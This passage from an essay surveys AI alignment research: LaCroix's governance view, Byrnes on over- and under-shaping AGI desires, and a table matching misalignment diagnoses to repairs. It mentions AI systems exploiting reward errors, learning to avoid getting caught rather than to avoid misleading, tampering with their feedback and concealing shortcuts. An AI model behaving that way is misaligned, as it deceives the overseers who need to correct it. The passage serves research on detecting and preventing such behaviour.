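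LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, applies this view to AI. He argues that misalignment can arise from the objective, from what people can observe, or from a conflict among the people whose interests are at stake, and that fixing one of these doesn't fix the others. His example is predictive policing. Software that forecasts crime from past arrests partly measures where the police have been, so it sends them back to the same neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests. The residents are harmed by this and have the least power to correct it.

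Better data would help with the first part of this. But even a perfectly specified and transparent system could serve the police department's interests while harming those of residents, and improving the observers would not settle whose interests should come first. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a governance problem, in which institutions have to decide whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

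Many technical researchers accept at least part of this. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that followed a conference with more than 100 participants, calls technical solutions necessary but not sufficient. It distinguishes verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether the specification meets the needs of users, developers or society. Most of the repairs to observers help with verification. Assistance games help with validation, but only for the people whose behaviour the system learns from.

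LaCroix's argument doesn't make the technical work less useful, because residents who want to contest a policing system need accurate evidence about what it does. The argument also leaves open how to weigh their interests against other people's. That question hardly arises for the driver assistant, because nearly everyone wants a working driver, but it becomes pressing when a system affects people who never chose to use it.

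### Correcting too much or too little

Every change to training raises the question of when to stop. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, considers a hypothetical future AI that learns somewhat as a brain does, with a reward function that continually reshapes what it wants. If the reshaping continues, the system's desires fit the reward function more and more closely, and the system ends up exploiting the function's errors. If the reshaping stops, the system keeps desires that reflect accidents of its early training and rest on vague concepts such as "helpfulness". Those desires may have strange results when the world changes.

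Byrnes doubts that stopping training early, a common remedy when a model fits noise in its data, would work here, because it relies on the system learning the intended aim before the loopholes. He suspects that the system would learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people's annoyance directly reinforces the first. He thinks more selective limits could help, such as updating some desires only when the reward is trustworthy, but he offers no complete solution.

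One reader replied that current language models already seem able to reason sensibly about fairly unfamiliar situations, using moral ideas learned from human culture. This is some evidence against the more pessimistic half of the argument. Byrnes answered a similar point by arguing that human writing, including science fiction, covers most of the situations people use to test these models, so those situations are less unfamiliar than they look.

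His system doesn't exist, and the argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement, but it describes a choice developers face now. The driver assistant's developer may teach it to produce logs she can't fault if she retrains it after every bad one, but if she stops after the first good month, it may keep a habit that happened to suit that month's machines.

### Matching the repair to the diagnosis

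| Diagnosis | Repair | Best evidence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system learned the wrong goal from a sound measure | More varied training | Moving the coin in a few per cent of CoinRun levels made the agent miss it much less often | Coincidences that nobody noticed |
| Nobody can write the measure out in full | Assistance game | A Minecraft assistant reduced the work that players had to do | A wrong model of the person |
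| The system pursues its score | Predictor without goals | Theoretical arguments | Forecasts that shape events, or a program that turns the predictor into an agent |
| Judges misread a result that the software can see more fully | Modelling the judge's beliefs | Proofs by Lang and Forré, and three of four simulated cases | Features that the judge never suspects |
| The full record shows what the result conceals | Monitor that keeps learning | Use of a forbidden source fell from 100 to 0 per cent in a small model | Edited records, and much more capable agents |
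| The model knows something that no record shows | Eliciting latent knowledge | Classifiers recovered 89 per cent of the gap in models with planted falsehoods | A reporter that predicts what people would believe |
| No single judge knows enough | Specialists who rule answers out | Estimates close to the answer key in Yin and colleagues' larger tests | Small errors by specialists, magnified when there are many options |
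| The work is too long to check | Debate | Human judges' accuracy rose from 60 to 88 per cent | Correct but unstable arguments, and selective framing |
| The exploit takes several steps to set up | MONA | Prevented such exploits in three experiments | One-step exploits, and good plans that overseers don't recognise |
| The system's actions can corrupt its feedback | Decoupled approval | A proof, and agents in a simulated world that didn't tamper | Lasting or targeted tampering |
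| Training contains loopholes that the developer can't close | Inoculation prompting | Wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent | The exploit itself remains |
| The model takes shortcuts and knows it | Rewarding admissions | Unconfessed misbehaviour in 4.4 per cent of cases | Faults that the model doesn't recognise |
| The measure serves some people at others' expense | Institutions through which those affected can contest it | LaCroix's analysis of cases such as predictive policing | No agreed way to weigh their interests |
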